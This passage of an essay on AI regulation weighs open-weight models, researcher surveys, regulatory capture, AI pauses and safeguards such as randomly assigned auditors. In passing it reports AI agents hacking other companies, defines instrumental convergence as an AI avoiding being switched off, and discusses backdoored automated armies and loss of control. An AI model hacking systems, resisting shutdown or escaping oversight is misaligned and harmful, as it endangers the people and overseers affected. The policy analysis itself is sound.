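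Delangue wants governments to treat model weights like steel, model-access services like car parts, and finished applications like cars. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* quotes him as saying, "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars", and points out that the argument suits a company that distributes weights. Rules for services and applications might never have applied to the attack on his own company, because OpenAI's agents were in internal testing. His separate proposal to require disclosure of every cyberattack by an AI agent would have covered it.

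Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the criminals Amodei worries about were never customers. The NCSC's warning contradicts part of this, since some attackers buy access to closed models through illegal resellers, and providers can close those accounts. But Krikorian is right that closing accounts doesn't affect copies of Chinese models people have already downloaded.

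LeCun's position has changed least. In late 2025, after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack that had needed almost no human help, LeCun accused such companies of using questionable studies to scare legislators into rules against open models, according to The Decoder. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his 2026 speech to a United Nations event, in which he called the dangers "very widely overstated". He considers it more dangerous for a few American and Chinese companies to control what everyone reads. His answer is Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared model without giving up their data.

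LeCun also said in that speech that language models are clever only at programming and mathematics. But hacking depends heavily on programming, so he concedes most of the basis for warnings about AI and cyberattacks. His doubts about human-level AI are more relevant to the fear of losing control of AI altogether.

Nathan Lambert has questioned his own position more openly. In July, he called the campaign against distillation regulatory capture (Lambert, 2026, *6 months to live for open models*). Anthropic led it, he wrote, and would gain if the government banned the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models. Anthropic answered the open-weights letter that month by saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but it did ask for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. That would amount to a ban if the remedy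 were to block imports, but not if it were to penalize fraudulent accounts, which would leave the models available.

In the autumn Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. After a wave of newly discovered software flaws in October, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. In November he called a major hack with a Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if". He has never thought that the most advanced models should be open.

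The main objection to the open communities' position is that most proposed defences against misuse assume attackers don't have the weights, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. On the other side, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that exemptions for cheaper models end abruptly just as open developers approach the leaders, a weakness that Amodei's proposals share.

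Some researchers want more than open weights. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues that science needs fully open-source models. The Allen Institute for AI has released training data and code along with the weights of its OLMo models, so researchers can trace an ability back to the text that produced it. Few of the most capable open-weight models allow this.

### Surveys of researchers

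Statements and petitions attract people who already agree with them, so surveys are a better guide to what researchers think. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. Many researchers therefore took the danger seriously without wanting a slowdown.

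Only about 15 percent of invited researchers took part, and they answered long before AI agents attacked anyone. The question about speed also included nothing about a pause or who would enforce one.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, though people can also learn an argument and reject it.

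None of these surveys singled out people who publish open models. Krikorian cites a figure showing that 79 percent of developers build with such models, but that measures use, and a developer could use today's open models while wanting limits on the next ones.

### Facts and trust

Several of these disputes are about facts. Investigators could find out how many attackers depend on open weights, and security companies could measure whether defenders with open models repair flaws faster. The next year of attacks will test Lambert's prediction about a leaked Mythos. Whether AI could escape human control altogether is also a factual question, but people have to decide what to do about it before decisive evidence arrives.

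Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the risks. Howard and LeCun object to a few companies controlling powerful AI even if those companies make no mistakes, so a better safety test would not satisfy them. According to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), LeCun told Axios not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He now has his own company, which is pursuing a different kind of AI. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

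Supporters of openness also disagree about whom to trust. LAION would put elected institutions in charge of the most powerful machines, while Howard fears that an official licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers rated international and scientific organisations highly, which favours LAION's model. They gave Facebook and Chinese technology companies low ratings, yet Facebook's parent, Meta, and several Chinese companies later published many of the leading open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights reduces how much people have to trust its developer, because others can examine the model and run it themselves, but it also means trusting everyone who downloads it.

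## Whether the danger could justify rules that favour large firms

People who distrust a few large companies could still accept a rule that favours those companies if it made a catastrophe much less likely. Whether they should accept it depends on the probabilities and harms involved, so showing who profits is not enough to settle the question.

### Motive and truth

A man who sells fire extinguishers gains when a landlord believes a building could burn down. His warning is weaker evidence because he would probably give it even if the building were safe, but his interest doesn't make the building any less flammable.

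A hypothetical calculation shows how much weaker an interested party's warning is as evidence. Suppose a legislator sees a 10 percent chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. An independent expert would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were safe, so the expert's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 31 percent. An executive who profits from alarm would warn 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 80 percent of the time if it were safe, so the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to 11 percent. The executive's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 10 percent.

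It isn't clear that AI executives profit from warning about AI's dangers. A warning may help win a rule that protects their company from competitors, but it can also frighten customers or lead to a rule the company opposes, and most of the industry's lobbying has been for weaker rules. An executive who wants no regulation also has an interest in reassuring people, so that reassurance deserves the same skepticism as a warning.

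A legislator who has to rely on the industry's experts can still trust some of their claims more than others. Companies' reports of their own failures are fairly strong evidence, since they are embarrassing and outsiders can often check them. OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked other companies is useful evidence about AI agents, but it doesn't support any view OpenAI may have about who should need a licence.

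Testimony is also more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but he could still be wrong. The number of insiders who agree is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same internal results and because people who find the danger absurd, or so great that nobody should build AI at all, are less likely to join a company's safety team.

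### A break-even example

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent. By helping a few companies pull ahead, it also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes lasting power. These numbers are an illustration, not estimates. The rule does more good than harm if

Δc × Hc > Δp × Hp

where Δc is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe (1 point), Δp is the added chance of a seizure of power (0.5 points), and Hc and Hp are the harms of each. On these numbers the rule is worth having unless a seizure of power would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

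The table changes one assumption at a time. Its gains and losses are percentage-point changes in the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Assumption | Gain | Loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes are permanent and as bad as extinction | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A seizure of power is half as bad | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| People eventually undo four in five seizures of power | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
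| The catastrophe is one that people recover from, a tenth as bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe only to 4.8 percent | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The row on undoing seizures of power leaves out the harm done before people recover, which could be terrible. Reversibility still matters a great deal. Preventing a recoverable disaster, such as a wave of cyberattacks that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, can't justify a rule that adds much risk of permanent tyranny, but actually reducing the risk of extinction might.

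The last row shows that capture can also make a rule less effective. If the leading companies decide what their auditors look for, the rule's benefit shrinks while its burdens stay the same, so we can't assume that a captured rule would reduce risk by the full amount promised for the original design.

The example leaves out ordinary costs such as higher prices. One percentage point of risk to eight billion lives is 80 million expected deaths, and more expensive software matters little by comparison. But this also makes the reasoning easy to abuse. Someone could invent a risk reduction of just a hundredth of a point, and the 800,000 expected deaths it would prevent would seem to excuse almost any monopoly.

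One defence is to compare the rule with the best alternative rather than with no rule. Suppose a version that spares small developers cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4.2 percent and adds only 0.1 points of risk from concentrated power. If both outcomes are as bad as extinction, its net benefit is 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the version that favours large firms. Supporters of the version that favours large firms would then have to explain what the extra protection for those firms achieves.

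### The 2023 debate on pausing

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Most participants thought AI might be catastrophically dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help.

The essay that drew most of the discussion argued that a realistic pause would backfire because safety researchers would have to test their ideas on old models, and development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Its best argument was that chips would keep improving. If their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years during a ten-year pause on large training runs, developers would end the pause with hardware 16 times as good for the money. AI could then improve in one sudden jump, leaving little time to correct mistakes and giving immense power to one or a handful of systems.

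Others favoured a short pause just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers would have better models to study. A shorter pause also answers much of the argument about chips, since at the same rate chips would improve by only about a third in a year. But someone would have to recognise when to start the pause, and the companies that would have to stop are the best placed to do that.

Another participant worried that people seeking political power would want to control any panel with broad discretion to approve uses of AI, and that its officials would have a strong incentive never to accept that the safety problem had been solved. The proposed remedy was to let the panel decide only on narrow safety grounds, using objective measurements. That would make favouritism easier to spot, but officials might then be unable to stop a model that was dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure.

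A pause might also last longer than needed. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. He argued that a pause lasting decades would probably need a worldwide police state. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, training a human-level system might eventually take only 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price was falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people to prevent anyone from training such a system.

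Barnett conceded that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. But he wanted strong evidence of catastrophe before risking a police state to prevent it, and he thought the case was mostly abstract. AI agents have since attacked real companies. This partly answers his objection, but breaking into computers is far less serious than killing everyone. Critics of his political argument replied that ambitious treaties usually fail because governments refuse to sign them or ignore them. None so far has produced a global tyranny. That record is reassuring about treaties in general, but no earlier treaty has tried to suppress a technology that is this profitable and might one day run on a laptop.

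### Could captured rules raise the risk?

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, made a broader case against government control. He argued that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so they are poorly suited to protect people from the misuse of AI or from AI that acts against human interests. When a commenter objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit, he answered that owners do look ahead. A retiring farmer, for example, doesn't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. That reasoning holds for damage to the farm itself, but the price of an AI company reflects little of the harm its models might do to strangers, and none of the harm if they killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

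In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo complained that it ignored what supporters of regulation believe. He wrote that they know regulation often goes wrong but expect a world without it to do even worse. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that these supporters had hardly examined how capture might increase the danger. He thought rules strong enough to satisfy people who think doom is more than 80 percent likely could cause their own catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or by putting governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would have done it better. He argued that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses anyway, so they should avoid drastic steps that would do harm if they are wrong.

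Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but surgeons know roughly how often an operation succeeds, and nobody has such a record for AI rules. He recalled telling Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and he feared a "selective pause" that would spare the large companies that most needed to stop. That fear was part of why he had left OpenAI. He preferred simple measures, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, or a plain pause, because companies can more easily corrupt a complicated scheme of tests and precautions.

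Simple rules make exemptions harder to hide, but they can still be unfair. A limit on training, for example, could protect companies that already sell models above the limit. A reporting duty carries less of this risk because it leaves every developer free to compete.

Tabarrok also doubted that careful campaigners could keep control of a good rule. Environmentalists won the legal powers they wanted in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes American agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. Other people later used those powers for different ends, such as suing to delay wind farms and power lines. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a related case through very short stories about rules that backfire. It does not predict that all of them will come true, and such stories are better for finding weaknesses in a draft rule than for estimating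 how often rules fail.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Barnett suggested on LessWrong that, to be worthwhile, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, since about 0.7 percent of people die each year and advanced AI might have saved them. He doubted that it would. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. They therefore disagreed mostly about how much researchers could learn in a year, and neither had much evidence.

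Carlsmith made a similar calculation in his 2026 essay, putting the yearly death rate at 0.75 percent and the yearly risk of another catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year cut the risk of losing control of AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure is for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this threshold but later years might not, so he objects to demands for near-certain safety before development resumes.

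Carlsmith worries less about concentrated power under national regulation, because a regulator can allow or halt development without owning the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Competing AI companies could likewise show their safety evidence to officials who kept it secret from rivals. Hostile countries have no neutral body to do this. Each would expect the inspectors to leak its methods, which pushes governments towards sharing one project or letting the strongest country impose the rules.

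The aviation example shows that he is right, but also that his point is limited. The regulator has not absorbed the industry, but Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners. The main reason is probably the enormous cost of designing one, and certification adds to that cost. An AI regulator that never took over the development of models could still oversee a market with only two sellers.

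Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a pause helps with every danger. Safety research rarely goes backwards, but the balance of power could get steadily worse during a pause. Wei Dai, who wrote in the LessWrong thread that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, instead supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. He thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely.

### When concentrated power is the catastrophe

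People who plan a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an automated army could remove this obstacle. A foreign enemy might take control of it by hacking, the company that built it might keep a backdoor, or a sitting leader might use it to stay in power. A company or country at the frontier could also turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody had yet exploited.

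Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how governments might come to depend on AI companies. They will need AI to repair software as fast as AI finds flaws in it, and to detect fraud committed with AI. Eventually every country's military will rely on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. Cotra thinks this would be precarious even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted, particularly if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The top companies are now months apart, but a few months could become a decisive lead if progress were fast enough.

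*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate: a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines a simple model with guesses, and its range is wide. If both assumptions had a 30 percent chance of coming true together, the overall risk would be about 7 percent. To add the 0.5 percentage points in the break-even example to the overall risk, a rule would have to raise the 23 percent to nearly 25 percent.

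Routes that involve the head of an AI company alone account for only about 8 of the 23 points, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company, and an autocracy that overtakes the democracies.

If nonplus is roughly right, some safety rules reduce this risk and others increase it. Reporting duties and inspections help a government notice a company that is becoming too powerful. But an ambitious president with wide discretion over which models may go on sale can trade approval for a company's loyalty. A rule that leaves only one or two companies in business makes that bargain easier, because the president needs fewer partners and employees who object have fewer places to go.

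Power may concentrate even without safety rules. *All Watched Over* (2026) calls this a possible "default path", since better AI has so far required ever larger data centres that few can afford. Critics can therefore blame a rule only for any further concentration it causes.

They also need to show why it would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't amount to catastrophe, and calls for an explanation of how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Some of the evidence falls well short of this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, one comment treats the ten largest companies' 38 percent share of the S&P 500 stock index as "fairly conclusive". That is much weaker evidence than an army that obeys one person would be, because a stock market crash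 could wipe out much of the companies' wealth, and it doesn't let a company cancel an election.

### Safeguards against capture

Waiting for a rule that no company can capture also carries a risk, because governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in the meantime. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how this could happen. The alternative is to pass imperfect rules with protections against capture.

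**Publicly funded expertise** lets officials check what companies tell them about their models. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart already test models, but the companies can pay specialists far more and still control access to unreleased models. Politicians can also abolish an adviser they find inconvenient or too expensive. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s but stopped funding it in 1995. Guaranteeing funding for several years would help. The money could come from a levy on the largest developers, provided they couldn't threaten to withhold it.

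Officials may also be lenient with a company they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Yet the prospect of a better job can make officials stricter, if they want to demonstrate their skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues found this pattern overall among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with signs of leniency in some groups.

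A ban on joining a regulated company for two years after leaving office would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer. It might also deter the people the regulator most needs, because few employers outside the industry can use their knowledge. The government could pay former officials during the waiting period, which would cost little compared with the harm done by a regulator that doesn't understand the models. Some former officials would still get around the ban by advising the same companies through a law firm.

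Expiry dates make incumbents defend a protective rule in public every few years, and Carlsmith suggests them for international bodies as well. But a temporary restriction can still become permanent, or it can lapse while it is needed. Barnett's example of the first is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power generation for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power altogether. The German parliament voted for that, so it was not necessarily a failure, but it shows that a time limit guarantees little when the politics has changed. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If an AI safety rule expired automatically, companies that disliked it would only have to prevent a renewal vote, even if the danger had grown.

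Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets in 2019. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which could help small developers. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a limited step in this direction. The White House Accord lacks the government's part of the scheme. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it names no public authority to receive audit reports or impose penalties.

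If AI developers choose their own auditors, they may hire the most lenient ones. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

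An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the common fund, but repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector can measure a smokestack's emissions every day, whereas a lax AI auditor might look as good as a strict one for years, until a catastrophe that both were supposed to prevent. The government could instead give auditors test models in which it had planted dangerous faults, and withdraw the licences of those who failed to find them.
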